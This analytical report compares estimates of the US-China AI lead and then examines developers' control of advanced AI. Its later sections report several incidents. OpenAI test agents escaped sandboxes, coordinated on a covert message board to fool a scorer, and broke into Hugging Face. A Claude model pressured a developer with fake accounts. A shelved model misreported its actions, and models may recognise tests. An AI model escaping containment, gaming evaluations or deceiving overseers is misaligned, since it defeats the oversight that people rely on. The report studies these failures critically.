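| October 2021 | Nicolas Chaillan | China had in effect already won | Had just resigned as the US Air Force's software chief over the slow pace of change |
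| April 2024 | Joe Tsai | China two years behind | Chairman of Alibaba, which develops AI models |
| July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng | Commonly put at one to two years, but the real gap was in originality | Founder of DeepSeek |
| December 2024 | Eric Schmidt | Had thought the lead was a couple of years, but China had caught up in six months | Former head of Google, and an investor in AI |
| March 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee | Three months in some core technologies, down from six to nine | Founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI |
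| June 2025 | David Sacks | Three to six months | White House AI adviser, who favoured freer exports of American chips |
| September 2025 | Howard Lutnick | DeepSeek "trailing far behind" | Commerce Secretary, whose department had run the tests |
| November 2025 | Jensen Huang | China "nanoseconds behind" | Head of Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips to China |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis | A matter of months | Head of Google DeepMind, which competes with Chinese developers |
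| April 2026 | Kyle Chan | Several months or more | Researcher at the Brookings Institution, testifying to Congress |
| October 2026 | Zhang Yaqin | Two to three months | Head of a Tsinghua University AI institute and former president of the Chinese company Baidu |

Some of these statements cannot be tested. Nobody can check Huang's claim that China is "nanoseconds behind", which TheWhiteBox's *US China War Guide for 2026 Part Two* quotes as an example of a misleading way to see the contest. Lutnick's phrase "far behind" was his own summary of CAISI's first tests of DeepSeek, and appeared in NIST's announcement of them, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than DeepSeek's best in software engineering and hacking, but CAISI did not convert the difference into months.

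Numerical estimates of the lead can be compared with Epoch's index, although it is only one measure of the gap. When Tsai said in April 2024 that China was two years behind, no Chinese model had yet surpassed GPT-4, which was 13 months old, so the lag was a little over a year. Tsai made an alarm error because he overstated how far behind his own side was, while an American who believed the same figure was making an optimism error. Schmidt had believed a similar figure, but by December 2024 he was saying that China had caught up. On Epoch's index, the gap never fell below four months between 2023 and the end of 2025. If Schmidt meant that the two countries were level, he had gone from an optimism error to an alarm error in about a year.

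A speaker's interest is worth knowing, but it does not reveal whether the speaker is overstating or understating the lead. A company that wants to export chips can use a small lead to argue that restrictions have failed, and an official who wants tighter restrictions can use the same lead to argue that the danger is urgent. The 2021 commission wanted money and warned of defeat, while Lutnick wanted to present the administration's policy as a success and announced American dominance.

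Zhang told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough, and that the remaining gap of two to three months was roughly one generation of models. His figure for the earlier gap is at least 10 months longer than Epoch's maximum of 14 months. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) said China had been up to five years behind. Exaggerating the earlier gap makes China's progress look faster than it was, whatever the present gap is.

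Other Chinese experts have been more cautious. Yu Xiaohui, former head of a government research institute for information technology, thought Chinese models were broadly comparable to American ones in basic abilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and using tools. CAISI found V4 weakest in much the same areas. The agreement is reassuring because Yu had no reason to flatter American models and was not relying on an American agency's private tests. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of the AI company Zhipu, said China still had to catch up in high-end chips and the basic design of AI systems. Chinese experts may have reasons for modesty, however, such as winning state support or avoiding further American restrictions.

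### What the numbers leave out

CAISI and Epoch compare publicly available models, but developers have stronger ones that they have not released. Epoch warns that its estimate may understate the gap because leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If a Chinese company released its best model as soon as it was ready, measuring by release dates would understate the American lead by those six weeks. This correction is a guess, because outsiders know less about Chinese companies' unreleased models.

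Comparing only each country's best model also ignores how many strong developers each country has. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American champions against a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* judges the gap among Chinese companies to be much narrower than the gap between China and the United States. If DeepSeek fell behind, another Chinese company would probably take its place without adding much to China's lag.

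The scores also leave out cost. In CAISI's tests, V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. In September 2025 CAISI had found the opposite: an American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. A business that uses a model to answer large numbers of routine questions may care more about cost than about a few months of capability.

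AI's effect on a country's economy depends on how widely people use it. Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI to improve many industries and services, rather than to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts this with an American preoccupation with general intelligence, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) also describes divergent national strategies. JPMorganChase presents them as two bets, with the United States ahead in frontier models and China counting on adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems. If China's bet is right, it could gain more from AI than the United States while remaining eight months behind on every benchmark.

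Good figures on adoption are harder to find than benchmark scores. China Daily reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, and had handled about 85 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in 30 days. But OpenRouter makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model, so its customers may care more about price than other users do, and the figure omits everyone who uses ChatGPT or a Chinese chatbot directly. Downloads of open-weight models are also an unreliable measure of use, because one company may download a model and never use it while another serves millions of people from a single copy.

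Military use is the largest omission for a net assessment. Apart from hacking, none of CAISI's benchmarks resembles a military task. An army's advantage from AI depends on its data, its secure computers, the training of its staff, whether commanders trust the results, and how quickly it can put a model into service. If American forces took eighteen months to approve and install a new model and Chinese forces took six, then even with an eight-month lead in released models, the Americans would be using models four months behind those of the Chinese. These figures are invented, and the real delays may favour either side, but such delays matter as much as the gap that the benchmarks measure.

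## DeepSeek R1, Kimi K3 and what they did to the estimates

Two Chinese models changed many people's estimates of the American lead within days of their release. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Each time, prominent commentators concluded that China had caught up, but broader tests put it several months behind, roughly in line with existing trends.

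### DeepSeek R1

In 2024 people commonly estimated that China was one or two years behind the United States. R1 made that look far too long, because it nearly matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed in September 2024 and released in full that December. Both are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. DeepSeek gave R1 mathematics and programming problems that a computer could mark, had it try each one many times, and adjusted it to make successful attempts more likely. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, and o1 79.2 per cent. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 for free.

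On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent as investors feared that AI developers would need far fewer chips. The fall took almost $600 billion off the company's value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

The fear about chips came largely from DeepSeek's claim that training V3, the model underneath R1, cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated this from 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers a single training run and leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi recalls that people compared it with the entire budgets of American companies. He also attributes the shock to DeepSeek's free app, which showed users the model's reasoning when OpenAI hid it, and to the timing of the release. DeepSeek released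 R1 as soon as it could, with little safety testing, and just before a series of American releases. Within two weeks it was clear that the Americans were still ahead. He puts DeepSeek roughly eight months behind at the time, though closer in some respects.

Other evidence supports a figure of that size. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter chip controls, but Epoch AI's index also shows Chinese models between four and 14 months behind from 2023 through 2025. Epoch calculated this later, so nobody could have consulted it at the time. But DeepSeek had given some warning by previewing R1 in November 2024 and releasing V3 that December. People who still believed in a two-year lead were right to be surprised, but many of them then overcorrected.

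### The headlines about Kimi K3

Eighteen months later, the accepted estimate of the American lead was lower. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that American executives and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. According to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected China to match Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model, until early 2027. But Epoch AI had already found that open-weight models had been only four months behind on average since January.

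Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. Axios declared that America's "commanding lead" was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", as quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Google's shares fell 4.4 per cent on the day and Nvidia's more than 2 per cent. Moonshot itself was more modest, saying that K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

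Axios relied mainly on the votes at Arena, where K3 had come first in front-end coding, the building of the parts of a website that users see. The Decoder gives the ratings as 1,679 for K3 and 1,631 for Fable 5, a gap that means voters would prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. K3's first place was an achievement, since no Chinese model had led that ranking before, but front-end coding is a small part of what a frontier model can do.

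### What the tests found

The table compares K3 with the best American models on several kinds of work. The Decoder reported the front-end coding and mathematics results. The office-work ratings come from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), and the hacking results come from a joint British and American evaluation.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding, rating | 1,679 | 1,631 |
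| Office work, rating | 1,543 | 1,574 |
| Hardest tier of FrontierMath | about 39% | close to 90% |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, tasks ending in full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Simulated network attack, average step reached | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Simulated network attack, completed attempts | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

K3 also scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' general index, about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both a few weeks or months old. Axios reported that K3 cost 40 per cent less than Opus 4.8, but Artificial Analysis found it cost more to run on office work and took nearly an hour per task. Both can be right, because a model with a low price per token is still expensive if it uses many more tokens.

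The hacking results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, the counterpart of the American office that had tested DeepSeek V4. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and scores how far the model gets towards exploiting them. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. K3 never achieved this, while the best American models did so on about half the tasks.

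For the network attack, the evaluators built an imitation company network of about twenty machines, which they thought would take a human expert some 20 hours to break through. K3 got all the way through in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders. K3 could therefore attack a small, badly defended network by itself, at least if nobody was watching for intruders.

The joint evaluation has limits. The testers turned off the American models' safeguards to measure maximum capability, so ordinary users would have found those models less helpful for hacking. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, presents 32.2 per cent as K3's overall cyber score, although that figure comes from ExploitBench alone. But K3 was also well behind in the network attack, which was a separate test.

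### Why the lags differ

The analyst scaling01 calculated K3's backward-looking lag, the time since American models were at its level, as 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis' index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's. Each range comes from the American models that scored just below and just above K3, which on Epoch's index were GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Lines fitted to several years of releases gave longer lags, about three months on Artificial Analysis' index and six months on Epoch's.

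The lags differ mainly because Artificial Analysis' index gives more weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, while Epoch's includes FrontierMath, on which K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Moonshot's choice of tests also suited K3. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, 24 covered vision or agent tasks, and none covered hacking. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and Fable 5 on 12.

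The longest figure, a forward-looking lag of about 11 months, is measured instead from Mythos Preview, a model stronger than any on general release, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. scaling01 put its score on Epoch's index at about 161, against 155.5 for K3, and projected that Chinese models would reach 161 on 7 March 2027. That is 11 months after Mythos Preview appeared but less than eight months after K3 did. Uncertainty in the Chinese trend alone gives the 11-month figure a range of about nine to 14 months.

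So K3 could lead in front-end coding, trail by a month or two on everyday agent work and by about five months in general ability, and still need most of a year to match Mythos Preview. Fortune's description of K3 as a "Mythos-level" model was wrong at least for hacking. According to thezvi, a preliminary score on Epoch's index put K3 exactly on the Chinese trend line, and he guessed that it was six months behind. K3's size probably accounts for much of its improvement over earlier Chinese models, and he doubted that Moonshot could soon make another such jump.

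### Later tests

Before K3's release, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It based the estimate on DeepSeek V4 and on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from February in hacking and one from December in overall ability. The Decoder judged that K3's results fitted the British estimate.

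In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported a more worrying result, that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits by itself. Anthropic had first announced this ability in Mythos Preview five months earlier. The chairmen of two House committees then wrote in the foreword to a November report that China could no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in hacking.

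This went further than the tests justified. Two models can have the same kind of ability in very different amounts. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the closed frontier, which would put it level with the frontier of around February or March, shortly before Mythos Preview's announcement. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once but trailed the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The chairmen still had a point about the danger. A defender preparing for criminals who build exploits automatically needs to know when a free model can first do so, and that happened sooner than a forecast of general ability would have suggested.

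Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a retrained version of K3, on 23 October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives its score on the Artificial Analysis index as 55, the fourth highest. The same comparison lists the original K3 at 44, although it had scored 57 in July. K3 had not changed, so the evaluator must have changed the index. On one newer test, of command-line work, K3 scored 13 per cent and K3.1 Pro 67 per cent. The gains on hard questions were much smaller, for example from 23 to 25 per cent in research-level physics. By December EconoTimes put K3.1 Pro's score at 46 or 47, perhaps because of another revision. A lag calculated from the July index therefore cannot be compared directly with one from the autumn.

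### Chips

How long China takes to close the gap depends partly on how many advanced chips its developers can use. They need chips to train models, run the experiments that improve them, and answer customers' questions. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after K3's release because it lacked the capacity to serve everyone.

The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, but the rules have changed. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. It allowed them again that summer, and in December it agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. A forecast of China's chip supply based on the rules of early 2025 would have needed three revisions by the end of the year.

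Smuggled chips are harder to count. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, a range so wide that smuggling could have been either a minor or a major source of supply.

American officials have also tried to forecast China's own chip production. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Private analysts put its output several times higher, probably in part because they counted different things. Huawei had a stock of processors that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made before learning who the real customer was. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, put this stock at more than two million. An official who counted only what Chinese factories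 could make might have been right about the factories but still have underestimated Huawei's supply, as American analysts underestimated the Soviet uranium supply when they relied on old surveys.

Chinese developers could also rent American chips in other countries, which the Commerce Department moved to restrict in November 2026. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes a rule that restricts sales to outside companies' data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) adds that the rules cover remote access to advanced chips and servers.

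The early effects look substantial. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the new rules, together with American companies' efforts to stop copying, were delaying Zhipu's GLM-5.5. EconoTimes reported that the model, due in November, might not appear until 2027, and that the time between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to a year or more. If so, scaling01's forecast of 11 months may be too short, since it extends a trend from years when Chinese companies could still rent these chips. But a delay of a few weeks is weak evidence of how good GLM-5.5 will be.

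### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's answers. Either way, the developer gets good training material without having to work out how to produce it.

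American companies have complained about this since R1. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation campaigns involving millions of exchanges, according to Axios. The House Homeland Security Committee alleged more broadly, in a November 2026 report published with the House Select Committee on China, that "much" of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply the training data. The report's foreword adds that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and intermediary networks to collect the outputs. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the investigation began in April and focused on American companies' use of Chinese models.

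DeepSeek has denied part of this. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, the company's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text from OpenAI's models. Their answer covers only R1, which dates from early 2025, and does not address the later accusations against Moonshot.

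Proof that a company copied would not show how much it gained. thezvi thinks K3 learned from Claude, probably mostly from Fable 5, but that this is far from the whole explanation for its performance. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, also doubted that distillation could explain away K3's performance, even though his employer would benefit if people thought it could. scaling01 noticed that leading Chinese companies had been improving faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis' index since the autumn of 2025, and suspected that distillation had helped. He also listed other explanations, including that following is easier than leading and that the index tests publicly known skills that any company can train for.

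K3's weakness at hacking fits the idea that it learned by copying American models, which refuse many hacking requests, so a copier can learn little about hacking from them. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 fits less well, because CAISI found it closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, and one would expect the reverse if it had learned mainly from such models. Neither case settles the matter, because hacking ability may partly follow from programming skill, which a company can copy.

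Even if copying accounts for a modest part of Chinese progress, it could have a large effect on the gap. Suppose American models gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index, and Chinese companies gain 10 points from their own work and 4 from copying. Copying then explains less than a third of Chinese progress. But the gap stays the same only because of it. If the gap is 8 points and copying stops, after a year it will be

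8 + (14 − 10) = 12 points

and the backward-looking lag will have grown from about seven months to about ten. The division between 10 and 4 is invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real one. Copying also becomes less useful as the follower gets closer, so it can keep a gap small but cannot by itself put the follower ahead.

In November, the government restricted chips while American companies were tightening their defences against distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both. If the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible, and therefore how much distillation had mattered.

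### Which estimates held up

The table scores the main estimates, with positive scores indicating optimism about the American lead. For R1 it uses thezvi's figure of eight months, and for K3 it uses the range of 4.4 to 6.1 months that scaling01 obtained from Epoch's index. Both measurements are uncertain by a month or more.

| Estimate of the American lead | When people held it | Error in months |
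|---|---|---|
| One to two years | Before R1 | +4 to +16 |
| None, China had caught up | After R1 | about −8 |
| Six to 12 months | Before K3 | 0 to +8 |
| Four months on average | Before K3 | −2 to 0 |
| None, the lead was gone | After K3 | −6 to −4 |

Both releases showed that some estimates had been too optimistic, and both then caused alarm. R1 revealed much more optimism than K3 did, because by July 2026 the low end of the accepted range was about right. R1 also caused slightly more alarm, although K3 came closer to the best American models. The table omits CAISI's figure of eight months because that figure described DeepSeek V4 in April, and a better model from another company three months later does not show that it was wrong.

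The more reliable estimates came from people who combined many tests and compared the results with earlier releases. UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months for hacking also held up reasonably well, since Barry's later figure for GLM-5.3 was at the upper end of that range. Kessler's forecast of Huawei's output looks optimistic, but how optimistic depends on how one counts the TSMC processors.

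Scaling01's forecast is still open. It will have been too optimistic about the American lead if a Chinese model reaches Mythos Preview's score before 28 December 2026, and too pessimistic if none does by 18 June 2027.

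## Developers' confidence that they can control advanced AI

Estimates of the American lead count every strong American model as an American asset, which is fair only if the company that built the model can control it. Developers now run many models as agents, which use computer tools to work through long tasks by themselves. Developers have given specific assurances about these agents, such as that an agent under test cannot reach the internet, and several of these proved wrong in 2026. They have also made the broader judgment that the risk of a catastrophe is low, which is much harder to check.

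### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use and was relying on isolation. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant most agents to have no contact with one another and disabled internet access for some tasks. OpenAI still called this "a secure environment" in a heading of the technical report it published afterwards.

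The agents had been getting round these limits since May.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents | – |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet | One team noticed messages and internet access |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | A security tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | Took the service offline and revoked the agents' access |
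| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not know |
| 19 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | Noticed unusual activity and began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | – | Linked the activity to Hugging Face, then told the company and the public |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

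An OpenAI team saw the first signs 54 days before the alarm that exposed the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the decision of 27 June, when responders already knew that agents were using a message board. Yet the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. Sociologists who think organisations can run dangerous technology safely expect those organisations to learn from small failures, but here only the people who happened to see the failures knew about them.

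METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, jointly investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most often, the agents were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

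The test itself encouraged the agents to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Many agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the extra attacks could not have improved their scores. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar cheating, which may have made the behaviour more likely.

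This was a simple control error, because OpenAI had expected its barriers to hold and they did not. The company could say in its defence that the test was meant to find out what its models could do, and that the main model was a prototype it never meant to release. It also maintains that the safeguards in its public products would have caught the attack. That may be true, but it is another assurance about safeguards that nobody had tested against these agents at the time. METR and Redwood could not settle the point, because OpenAI limited their work to the agents' behaviour and, as Fortune (2026) reported, to the week of 7 to 13 July. The evidence about what OpenAI knew, and when, comes from OpenAI itself, though it is easier to believe because much of it embarrasses the company.

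### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic then searched its own tests and on 30 July disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had accessed real outside systems. The instructions had described the tests as a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given Claude an open connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed others. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January.

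The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Four incidents in 481 million is a rate of one in 120 million, but many of those transcripts recorded work that gave Claude no occasion to attack anything. The first search covered hacking tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents in 141,000, or one in 47,000. A developer could honestly cite either rate to reassure the public, though they differ by a factor of about 2,500.

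Anthropic was mistaken about the connection, but people can still disagree about what the incidents show about Claude. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack a real company without meaning to. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from the letter. Anthropic's Dario Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

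The results of a test by the British government's AI Security Institute are harder to attribute to the test's set-up. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve harmful code. Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had detected that they were being watched.

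### The claim that the risk was low

Mythos 5 was one of the two main models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anthropic judged that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, was low. It argued, among other things, that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model was "very unlikely". If a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Its conclusion therefore depended heavily on such misalignment being very unlikely.

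METR criticized that part of the argument in October, in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

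The review was fairly light, because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

If the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reassurance will no longer hold as they improve. An argument that the models are well aligned would hold for longer, but METR did not think the evidence supported one. Anthropic based its argument partly on experience with earlier, weaker models, while admitting that behaviour might change suddenly as models grow. Scientists had the same difficulty when they estimated Castle Bravo's fallout by scaling up from a small explosion in Nevada.

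Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by its summer 2025 models "very low but not negligible", and METR (2025) agreed, partly because the models' abilities were limited. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its models had become more capable in the meantime, so the change does not show that the earlier rating was wrong.

Two other judgments look more like optimism errors. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had to revise its rating for chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in the automatic screening meant to block dangerous requests. The other judgment concerned AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered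 it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Behavioural tests could in principle settle whether a model is misaligned, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in March, METR (2026) warned that this could weaken the results. Suppose there is a chance *m* that a model is badly misaligned, and that such a model passes with probability *a*, because it recognises the test. A well-aligned model always passes. Once the model has passed, the chance that it is misaligned is

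*ma* / (*ma* + 1 − *m*)

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is misaligned before it is tested. If a misaligned model would recognise the test one time in ten, passing lowers the chance of misalignment to about 1 per cent. If it would recognise the test nine times in ten, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent. More tests of the same kind would add little if a model that can recognise one can recognise them all. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of how often the strongest models, if misaligned, would recognise a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns more generally that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

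Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather outsiders investigated specific questions and published their evidence. Events in 2026 support her view, since investigators could show that agents had reached the internet but could only offer a best guess about whether a catastrophe was unlikely.

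### Models that OpenAI held back

OpenAI did pause or slow some work when its checks gave bad results. After the break-in, it paused part of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its defences. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted one on 28 August under new safety requirements. It also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because the model's hacking ability might reach the level the company calls "critical". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this was the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited group, and reserved its strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers.

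On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it kept to what it was authorised to do and the other of whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). These failings were close to the faults behind the July break-in.

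The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests could detect a problem and that its managers would act on the result. But OpenAI gave up less than it seems. As Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month, so it still had a new model to sell. A test before release also would not have prevented the break-in, since the model mainly responsible was never going to be released. OpenAI has since dealt with this gap by requiring Astra and similar models to pass an alignment test before staff can use them internally.

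### Competition and testing

Fear of China does not always override caution. In July, alarm over Kimi K3 began three days before OpenAI detected its agents' activity, but OpenAI still paused training. Cotra reports that Anthropic also slowed some of its training to improve safety. However, both companies had just had accidents, and a company may be more willing to slow down after an accident than before one.

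Anthropic's stated strategy relies on Amodei's argument that a responsible company has far more influence on the rest of the industry if it is "at the frontier". A company that believes this has a reason to keep going and to judge its own tests sufficient, because falling behind would also seem to harm safety. Mowshowitz relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic's latest safety policy dropped its promises to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility and listed safety decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model. A weaker promise makes it easier to shorten testing under pressure, but it is not evidence that Anthropic has done so.

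Competition has limited what outsiders can check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access to private data and let them publish their main conclusions. But it removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a sensible precaution, but it leaves everyone else relying on METR's judgment.

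Comparing the two countries' developers is harder, because the outside reviews described above concern American companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour, but these are not evidence of how often agents misbehave inside DeepSeek or Moonshot. A country can easily look less in control than another because its companies publish their accidents and the other's do not.

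The hurried release of R1 and the lack of hacking tests among Moonshot's published benchmarks for K3 may be signs of overconfidence, but Moonshot may have run other tests privately. K3 is weak at hacking, so escaped K3 agents would probably have done less damage than OpenAI's did. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. After the break-in, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, which DeepSeek could not have done with R1 because its weights are public.

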